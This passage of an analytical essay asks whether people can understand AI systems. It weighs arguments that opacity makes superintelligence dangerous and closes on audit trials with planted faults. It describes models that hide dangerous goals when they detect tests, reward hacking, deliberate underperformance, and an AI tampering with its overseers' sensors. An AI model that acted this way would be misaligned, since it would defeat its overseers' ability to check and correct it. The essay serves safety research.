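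That argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because researchers can inspect every weight and activation. The comparison with animals still applies, but it is weaker than it looks. Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people can at least state the questions they supposedly can't answer. Monkeys also have no writing, mathematics or schools. The comparison makes it plausible that human minds have limits, but it doesn't identify a concept that people can't learn.

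The physicist David Deutsch took the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any other mind can. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a person with enough paper and time can carry out any program step by step, so no machine can compute something that a person could not. According to Deutsch, minds that can explain things differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their optimism on this idea.

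However, carrying out a program is different from understanding it, as Beisbart's super-scientist Susan illustrates. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. The man wouldn't know Chinese even if he and the rule book together ran a program that understands it, which Deutsch could argue is possible because understanding is itself a computation. A person can learn a machine's concept only if they can hold some usable version of it in mind, and the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that they can.

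### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best direct test so far comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong human players lacked and tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along worse continuations, z⁻. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that consistently gave the preferred continuation a higher score:

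$$v\cdot z^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}$$

They favoured lists with few non-zero entries, and treated each list as a candidate concept.

To check that a candidate concept was new, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players. They kept the concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. To check that it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.

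The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from about 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

All four players improved, but each round had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement amounts to one extra puzzle solved. No comparison group practised on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the last round.

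Better play doesn't prove understanding either, because a grandmaster might recognise a type of position and copy the type of move that AlphaZero makes there. By Hills's standard, someone who understood the concept could also say how the best move would change if a pawn stood on a different square. Asking the grandmasters to explain the concepts to other players would have been a harder test.

The teachability filter removed every candidate concept that the student network failed to learn, so the grandmasters never saw the concepts most likely to be unteachable. The study therefore supports the claim that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it can't show what share they could learn. The student network also had the same design as its teacher, so the concepts it could learn may differ from those people can learn.

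Researchers could instead try to teach people a random sample of the candidate concepts, including the rejected ones. If people learned a concept, that would prove it is learnable, but a failure would be inconclusive because a better teacher might succeed.

### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people can't understand AI using their existing vocabulary, because ordinary words have human meanings that may not fit what a model represents. They proposed inventing new words, as people did with "doomscrolling". A useful word has to be general enough to use often, but specific enough to tell people something.

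In one test, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the lists of numbers that represent those words. One new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In these examples people taught concepts to a model, which is easier than getting people to learn a model's concepts.

In a second study that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked a model to describe what its new words meant. They tested each description by putting it in a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions led them to "machine-only synonyms", their term for ordinary words that affect a model much as the new word does, although people see no connection. For example, asking for a "lack" answer led to short answers.

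This is a real difference between how people and models use words, but one sentence is enough to describe it. People don't know why the model makes the connection. Naming a concept also doesn't teach it, just as hearing the term "weak square" doesn't teach a chess beginner what it means.

### Patterns that people don't use

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that networks make these errors because they rely on patterns that are useful but that people don't notice.

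In the main experiment, the researchers chose a new label at random for each photograph, then altered the photograph until a network gave it that label. A photograph labelled "cat", for example, might still look like a dog to people. They trained a new network on a whole set of these pictures. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified about 63% of ordinary, unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. The faint alterations must have taught it something that helps to tell real cats from real dogs.

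Other researchers soon qualified this. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new one nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just faults. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from unaltered pictures labelled with another network's mistakes, because those mistakes contain some information about what the other network has learned. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the supposedly useful patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods. The patterns may therefore depend heavily on one way of training and be less general than they first seemed.

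People are somewhat sensitive to these patterns too. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" a little more often than chance, even with unlimited viewing time.

People can learn about patterns that they don't naturally use. People can't see the ultraviolet markings that bees see on flowers, but botanists study the markings in photographs. Researchers can likewise amplify a faint pattern in a picture or describe it mathematically. The 2019 experiment is good evidence that networks can use unfamiliar features, but not that any of those features are alien.

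### Whether different minds form the same concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth developed, is that the world makes some concepts useful to almost any mind. A container of gas has a huge number of molecules, but its effects on distant objects depend almost entirely on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any system that predicts gases efficiently should therefore learn something like temperature. If most concepts are like temperature in this way, it will be easier for people to find out what a model knows.

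Wentworth and David Lorell have worked out when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and Λ is a hidden quantity in someone's model of them. Their two conditions are:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either part of the data is enough to work out Λ.

If someone flips a coin 2,000 times, the coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second thousand flips from seeing the first thousand. Either thousand alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence.

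In 2025 they proved, roughly, that if two agents predict the same data equally well, a concept that meets these conditions in one agent's model is a function of the concepts in the other's. The theorem is useful because it replaces an intuition with conditions that researchers can check. But it assumes that the agents make the same predictions, so it doesn't cover machines that predict better than people do, which are the machines whose concepts people most need to translate.

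In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks trained on different data are converging on one shared representation of reality. Using captioned pictures, they checked whether pictures that a vision model represents as similar have captions that a language model represents as similar. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest agreement score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

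Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) built a program that translates one model's numerical representations of text into another's without training on matched examples. This would be very hard if the models organised text in unrelated ways. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that common measures of similarity can rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different models still represented the same items as close neighbours.

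Models could also converge with each other but not with people. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision networks with people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. Making the networks larger hardly improved the match, while the training data and objective mattered more. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million similar judgements from AI models about 1,854 everyday objects. They could account for the judgements with 66 dimensions, most of which people could easily name. This is good evidence of shared concepts, but we'd most expect to find shared concepts for everyday objects, especially in models trained on human writing.

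### What mathematicians understand of the Riemann proof

Advanced mathematics is a harder test. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies that the distribution of prime numbers never strays far from its expected pattern. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and came with no paper explaining it.

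Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs accepted it. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is quoted as saying in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

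Terence Tao made a similar distinction on the day of the release. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last.

Mathematicians understand the outline of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far certain weighted sums over prime numbers can rise above their expected values. A zero to the right of the line would break this limit, so there are none there, and a symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

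The estimate is the part people have yet to absorb. For primes up to x, its proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to a million, that means a chain of about a thousand lifts.

Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with help from AI models. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. After twelve days, people therefore had readable accounts of most of the argument, but not of its hardest part.

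The length of the original proof was a poor guide to how much there was to understand. Alpöge had said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, put the length at 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

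An earlier result shows how people can finish this work. Claude had proved that more than 67.25% of the same zeros are on the line and "simple", meaning that each counts only once. In *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri (2026) describes Claude's argument as technically intricate and its main mechanism as not immediately clear. Lamzouri then found a shorter and conceptually simpler proof using a known theorem about the spacing of the zeros.

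Nothing so far suggests that the Riemann proof uses alien concepts. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so every new notion in it is ultimately defined in terms of notions in the library. Zador, who is not a mathematician, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the argument depends on a new type of mathematics. But a person could check each part of a very long definition without understanding what it is for. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas.

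In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people insight, and that AI has therefore not proved the Riemann hypothesis. They are right that something valuable is missing, but the computer checks settle whether the hypothesis is true, so the remaining dispute is about what to call a proof. Sanderson (2026) makes a more practical suggestion in *If math is more than proof*. Mathematicians have rewarded proofs as a sign of understanding, and now that a proof can exist without understanding, they should give similar credit for explanations that show where the ideas come from.

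A readable account of a proof may not match the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a paper about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so someone could understand the written argument and still not know why the checked proof works. Similarly, Claude says it carries the 1 when it adds, but that description doesn't match how it adds.

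The Riemann proof is also something Claude helped produce, not a description of Claude, so mathematicians could understand every line of it without learning how the network found it. The case is evidence about whether people can learn ideas that a machine reached first, but they would need more than those ideas to explain the machine.

Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, similarly worries that machines may find working solutions to physics problems before anyone understands them. In 2025 his group and its collaborators published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, some so unusual that physicists do not yet know why they perform well. Physicists can use such a design without understanding it, so they may feel less pressure to explain it.

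Krenn and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an AI system should count as understanding something only if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. This test would reward systems that teach well, but it can't help detect concepts that people are unable to learn, because a system that used such a concept flawlessly would fail by definition.

Krenn's earlier work gives some reason for optimism. A program called Melvin produced an arrangement for entangling particles of light that its users had not expected. They studied it and found a general principle, now called entanglement by path identity, which physicists have since used to design other experiments themselves.

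## Arguments from opacity to danger, and the sense each needs

The physicists who used Melvin came to no harm while its design still puzzled them. But some writers on AI risk think that failing to understand a far more capable system, even temporarily, could be fatal. Their arguments rely on different kinds of opacity, so a discovery that answers one argument may not affect another.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. To find how much opacity an argument requires, we can write it out as numbered premises and see how far the premise about opacity can be weakened before the argument stops being valid.

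### Nobody understands the numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every ability. They predict that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds one with methods like today's and, in words that Lawfare quotes, "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Soares repeated both conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Together with MIRI's *The Problem*, published the same year, the book supports this argument:

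1. A superintelligence would very probably kill everyone if its developers could not choose or check its goals.
2. Developers cannot choose or check a system's goals unless they understand how it works inside.
3. Nobody now understands how advanced AI systems work inside.
4. Unless governments stop them, developers will build a superintelligence before that changes.
5. So unless governments stop them, developers will build something that very probably kills everyone.

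Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told US senators that people who look inside such a system see only "trillions of fractional numbers". In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the White House that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem, and it later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the book's website, a partner at the firm eventually acknowledged that this wasn't true.

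Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant. Interpretability researchers can rarely do anything similar, and the exceptions take great effort. In late 2024, for example, language models often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce found that when one model made this mistake, its strongest activations related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. The number 9.11 comes after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

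This argument does not require the ignorance to be permanent. MIRI expects that AI can in principle be built without these defects, although learning how could take several generations of researchers. It wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until then. Waiting for people to understand neural networks would be pointless if they were unknowable in principle.

The argument therefore depends only on present ignorance and a deadline, which premise 4 supplies. Refuting it on this point would require a way to read and check the goals of the most capable models before anyone builds a superintelligence, and labels for individual neurons are far from enough.

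A critic could also attack premise 2, because people often manage things they don't understand. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* gives the example of markets, which nobody designed and no individual fully understands or controls, but which still direct resources to where people value them most. Farmers likewise bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

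MIRI answers the comparison with wheat by pointing out that trial and error works only when people survive their errors. A farmer who bred a bad strain lost a harvest, but people might not survive their first serious mistake with a superintelligence. This reply also shows that opacity is dangerous here only when mistakes are irreversible.

Better interpretability might not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. They point out that reading a mind doesn't give anyone the power to change it as they like. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects that people would be horrified if they could see in detail how language models produce their answers, because they would find nothing like real concern for the goals they had set. MIRI expects this because training rewards what a system does and not what it aims at, a worry that would remain even if every weight were legible.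 Natural selection similarly favoured people who ate well, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food.

### A goal that a test would not reveal

Developers wouldn't need to understand a system's insides if they could discover its goals by watching it, but a test reveals a bad goal only if the system acts on that goal during the test. MIRI compares such a test to giving someone power in a board game, when they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse power.

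Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem in an interview with Daniel Filan. He imagined an AI system that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always no, so the system behaves perfectly. The argument is:

1. A model might have a dangerous goal and hide it whenever it detects a test.
2. Models can often detect tests.
3. So good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out a dangerous goal.
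4. Nobody has a feasible way to find out from a model's internals whether it has such a goal.
5. So developers cannot rule out that the model they are about to release has one.

There is now evidence for premise 2. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* states that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which a model hid secret instructions during evaluations. The model also reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that its developers would release it.

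How much this weakens a test depends on how reliably the model detects the test. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a dangerous goal, and a model with such a goal would reveal it in one test out of a hundred. If the model passes 500 independent tests, the suspicion should fall below 0.1%. If a dangerous model would never reveal its goal, the suspicion should stay at 10% however many tests the model passes.

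Tests can therefore be informative even if models detect most of them. But the tests in a real evaluation are seldom independent, because a model that recognises one artificial-looking test will probably recognise others like it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests strengthening behavioural methods, for example by having a second model check the first one's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and says such techniques might help a lot.

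The case for looking inside a model is that its activations may differ even when its behaviour doesn't. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* makes this point about an AI system that tampers with the process people use to oversee it. If the tampering succeeds, the overseers see exactly what they would see if the system had done its job, but something inside the system should still be different. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also gives deception and power-seeking as reasons to see inside models.

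Premise 4 concerns only whether a model is waiting for a chance to do harm. It might be feasible to answer that question even if the model is too large to trace and has no compact explanation as a whole. Researchers could also explain 99% of a model and still be unable to answer it, in which case the argument would be just as strong. The argument therefore needs opacity only in the sense of search hardness for that question.

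Neel Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes, which take little compute, can basically check whether a specific thought, such as one about sabotage, is present in a model. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum of activations, that researchers fit to labelled examples. It can find only the kind of thing its examples contain, and researchers usually have to stage examples of deception.

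A model with a dangerous goal may also have no deceptive thoughts while it is being tested. Filan gave the example of a model whose training ends on day 40 and which plans to behave well until day 50, then take over. On day 3 it only has to check the date. Xu replied that any good explanation of why the model behaves well in training will rely on that check always giving the same result. When the result changes on day 50, a monitor can raise the alarm without knowing what the model is about to do.

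The difficulty is false alarms. A model trained before 2024 will eventually encounter the year 2024 for the first time, and usually nothing bad will follow. Filan also imagined an AI system running the Russian military command during an attempted coup, which would have to think about problems it had never faced. Xu agreed that the central problem was telling harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. If new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, a million harmless examples should keep false alarms to about one in a million, but real-world cases aren't guaranteed to come from that distribution.

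Blind trials could refute premise 4. One team would give some models a hidden goal, and a second team, not told what the goals were, would try to identify those models by examining their internals. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out the second team's success, because it forbids only a test that works for every program.

MIRI would have two replies to a successful trial. It holds that models have no separate circuits for bad behaviour, since the same ability looks like power-seeking in one setting and useful initiative in another. It also warns that if developers reject every model whose thoughts look dangerous, they may end up with models whose dangerous thoughts they can't see. A convincing trial would therefore have to show that the method still works after developers have used it to select or train models. It should also include goals that nobody planted, if researchers can find any.

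### The vault and the two reporters

A model could mislead people without having a dangerous goal. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system controls it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people and carries it out.

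Most good-looking videos show a diamond that is really there. But some sequences of actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must take the fake or the picture into account, and in this sense it "knows" that something is wrong.

The natural remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers can train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their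 answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but when a theft leaves no visible trace, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

The argument from this example is:

1. Developers will use AI systems to choose plans that people cannot follow, and will judge the plans by their predicted results.
2. Some disastrous plans have predicted results that look good to people, although the model represents what is wrong.
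3. Training on questions that people can answer rewards a human simulator as much as a direct translator.
4. Nobody has a feasible way to make sure of getting the translator, or to tell which reporter the training has produced.
5. So developers may carry out a disastrous plan even though the model had the information that would have stopped them.

Translation is easy if the predictor records what is at each point in space, because the reporter can then search those points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry about an *ontology mismatch*, in which the predictor represents the world so differently from people that nothing in its representation clearly corresponds to a diamond. For example, a model might predict social trends from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any one person wants.

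This argument doesn't require the model to have alien concepts, because people understand what it means for a diamond to be gone. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explained that the thief's technology can be beyond human comprehension as long as the outcome isn't. The argument works if nobody can find how the model's concepts map to an ordinary human one. It also works if both reporters are available but no efficient method can tell them apart. Whether such a method exists is a version of one of Christiano's two questions about efficiency.

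Christiano and colleagues tried to make training distinguish between the reporters, and for each attempt they looked for a conceivable predictor that would defeat it. In one attempt, a person tampers with the vault while another watches, and the tamperer supplies the correct answers. A reporter that simulates the watcher will make mistakes if the watcher misses the tampering. But a reporter could instead simulate a watcher who thinks of every trick a person could devise. It would answer every training question correctly and still miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to people.

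Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor does. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the simulator.

A subtler idea penalises reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the final video. In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. The predictor may then compute that people will see nothing wrong before it computes whether there is a theft, so the simulator can answer first. Alignment Research Center's *ELK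 prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, because a translator's answers differ between situations that look the same. A bad reporter could get that reward by answering partly at random.

All these counterexamples involve imagined predictors, which trained predictors may not resemble. A theorem has since strengthened the case for premise 3. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers can't reward the answer for being true, only for passing whatever check they can make. An honest agent and one that predicts the result of the check can earn the same reward, even if the check is always right during training. Friedl and colleagues proved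 that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent.

The theorem doesn't establish premise 4. It rules out certainty, but honest agents could still be the usual result of training. It also covers only strategies that depend on behaviour, which leaves room for methods that examine the agent's internals. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes one of these. Researchers would find out why the diamond appears on camera when nobody has tampered with anything, then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. This is the method that Xu discussed with Filan, so it has the same problem with false alarms.

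An experiment could count heavily against premise 4 if the experimenters knew the truth and the people training the reporter didn't. If the reporter kept giving true answers where its trainers would have been wrong, it would be translating the model's information, not simulating the trainers. Christiano and colleagues could reply that such experiments only cover facts that some person knows, while the danger comes from models with information that nobody has. They also fear that a method that works at human level may fail soon after models pass that level, with little warning. That is a reason to want a solution for the worst case, but it doesn't make the worst case likely. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50%.

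### Why a better player's moves are hard to predict

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, is known for the point that people can't foresee what a much smarter mind will do. Chess shows why. If a beginner could predict every move of a grandmaster, the beginner could play as well as the grandmaster by making the predicted moves. People sometimes turn this into an argument that superintelligence is dangerous:

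1. People cannot predict the particular actions of a system that is far better than they are at choosing actions.
2. A superintelligence would be far better than people at choosing actions.
3. So people could not predict its particular actions.
4. A system is safe only if people can predict its particular actions.
5. So a superintelligence would not be safe.

This argument has no premise about the system's internals, so it would be just as valid if every weight were legible. Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number in the program meant, but they had to run it to find out where it would move. Peter Park argues that for some AI agents, even with a mechanistic model, the most efficient way to predict what an agent will do is probably to run it in its environment. Developers can rarely copy the real environment accurately enough to do this in advance.

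Premise 4 is the weak one, because people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps. Somebody who barely knows the rules of chess can't predict the twentieth move of Stockfish, the leading chess program, but can safely predict that it will beat any human opponent. They only need to know that the program is designed to win and how well it plays.

MIRI relies on this kind of prediction. It considers the specifics of what a superintelligence would do impossible to predict, but expects the result to be disastrous because most possible goals would be bad for people. It says that concluding from this uncertainty that good and bad outcomes are equally likely is like giving a lottery ticket a 50% chance because it will either win or lose. MIRI's reason to expect danger is therefore its claim about goals rather than unpredictability, and the lottery comparison is a reply to people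 who find unpredictability comforting.

The lottery comparison has its own weakness, because the danger depends on which goals training tends to produce, and counting the possible goals can't show that. Training doesn't draw goals at random from all the possible ones, just as it doesn't draw tables of answers at random.

A defender of premise 4 could say that the rules of chess limit how Stockfish can win, while a superintelligence in the real world would have far more options. If a hospital's managers told a powerful system to shorten the waiting list, it might turn patients away. The managers could predict that the list would get shorter and still be appalled by the method. MIRI similarly warns that a goal may be safe to give to a weak system but dangerous for a strong one, because developers can't foresee the strategies that the strong system will find.

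This reply supports a more modest premise, that people must be able to predict that a system will stay within acceptable limits. But premise 3 doesn't rule out such predictions. An owner can know that an agent with no write access won't delete the backups, even with no idea what else it will do. That guarantee is only as good as the access controls, and a superintelligence might find a flaw in them, but reading the agent's weights would not repair the flaw.

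### Explanations that are accurate and understandable

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never be able to understand some decisions of a superintelligent system, even in principle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), this is one part of a wider case that people can't control advanced AI. The argument is roughly this:

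1. An explanation of a decision is fully accurate only if it includes everything that contributed to the decision.
2. For some decisions of a superintelligent system, no explanation that includes everything will ever be short or simple enough for a person to understand.
3. So some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable.
4. Without such explanations, people cannot find the causes of failures or notice when the system starts to give wrong or manipulative answers.
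5. So people cannot make the system safe.

Because premise 2 includes the word "ever", it would be false if better tools or teaching could remove the obstacle. The argument therefore holds only if some decisions have no compact explanation or depend on concepts humans cannot grasp.

Yampolskiy supports the first possibility with the example of a program that approves loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. He argues that an explanation listing all hundred facts with their weights is useless to the applicant, and that one mentioning only the top two is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But an explanation can omit facts and still be accurate. Suppose the program approves anyone who scores at least 3. If an applicant's income and repayment record add 6 points, and the other 98 facts can't subtract more than 2 in total, then income and repayment record are enough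 to guarantee approval. An explanation that mentions only those two facts is short and correct. A borderline applicant may have no such explanation.

He also treats explanation as a form of lossless compression and points out that some strings can't be compressed. A counting argument proves this, but it doesn't show that the decisions of any trained network are among those strings. He considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes miss the best one. This is a real drawback, but a hospital might accept it, so the objection doesn't show that such a system is impossible.

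Another of his arguments uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, he reasons, some decisions have no explanation. But a proof would show that a decision is right, not why the system made it. A calculator with a loose wire might print the right answer to a sum, and a proof of that answer would not show how the wire affected the output.

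The second possibility is that some concepts are beyond human reach. Yampolskiy compares a superintelligence talking to people with an adult telling a small child where babies come from. He expects a barrier for any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how hard a concept is, so the figure doesn't identify anything that people can't learn. The comparison with a child doesn't show a permanent limit either, because the child will understand the full answer in a few years.

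The argument may also prove too much, because it applies to people and institutions as well as AI. No person can give a complete and accurate account of their own decisions. Yampolskiy accepts this, citing experiments in which split-brain patients sincerely made up reasons for what they had done, and suggests that unexplainability affects "all sufficiently complex intelligences". For an institution such as a central bank, a full account of why it raised interest rates would have to include everything that influenced each member of its committee. If a system could not be kept safe without such an account, courts, banks and governments would be beyond control. Yet people keep them in check, however imperfectly, with audits, appeals and elections. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim.

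Yampolskiy's best reply is that a superintelligence would be much more capable than a committee of bankers. People can catch each other's false explanations because they are about equally clever, but a superintelligence could fit its lies to what each listener knows and can check. This worry is serious, but it changes the argument, because the danger now comes from a gap in ability combined with a reason to deceive. The lack of a 100% accurate explanation adds little to this argument.

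Premise 2 would be hard to refute completely, since it claims only that some decisions are beyond explanation. Researchers could make it much less plausible by taking a random sample of decisions that exceed human ability and explaining them in terms people can learn. The explanations would have to predict correctly how each decision would change if the facts were different. Premise 4 would be easier to refute, by showing that partial explanations are enough to catch the errors that matter.

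Of these arguments, only Yampolskiy's depends on a limit that no budget could remove.

| Argument | Weakest opacity it needs | Finding that would defeat that premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands the numbers | Present ignorance that lasts until someone builds a superintelligence | A way to read and check the goals of the most capable models, available before then |
| Tests may miss a hidden goal | Search hardness for one question, whether this model has a dangerous goal | Blind trials in which researchers reliably find hidden goals, even after developers have trained models against the method |
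| A reporter may simulate people | No feasible translation from the model's concepts to ours, or no efficient way to tell the two reporters apart | A reporter that gives true answers where the people who trained it would be wrong |
| Nobody can predict a smarter agent's moves | None | None, because the argument has no premise about opacity; reliable limits on what the agent can do would answer it instead |
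| Some decisions are unexplainable | No compact explanation, or concepts beyond human reach, for at least some decisions | Learnable explanations for a random sample of superhuman decisions, which correctly predict how the decisions would change |

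## Safety plans that rely on understanding, and what would defeat them

Researchers have begun to run the kind of blind trials that could answer the argument about hidden goals, although most use simpler faults. These trials bear on a plan in Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay. He wants developers to examine a model's insides before they release it, much as doctors scan a brain, and he set Anthropic a goal of being able to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

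An audit like this only has to answer questions about chosen properties, such as whether the model flatters people or favours one country, so it doesn't need a full explanation of the model. Like the search for a hidden goal, it would fail if the properties that matter were computationally intractable to find.

A separate difficulty with "most" is that nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can say what share of them an audit has found. Researchers get around this by planting problems in a model themselves.

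### Looking for planted faults

In 2025, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another trial, auditors who could only observe models' behavior failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Trials with people are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't search for it again.

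Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Half the versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

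The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
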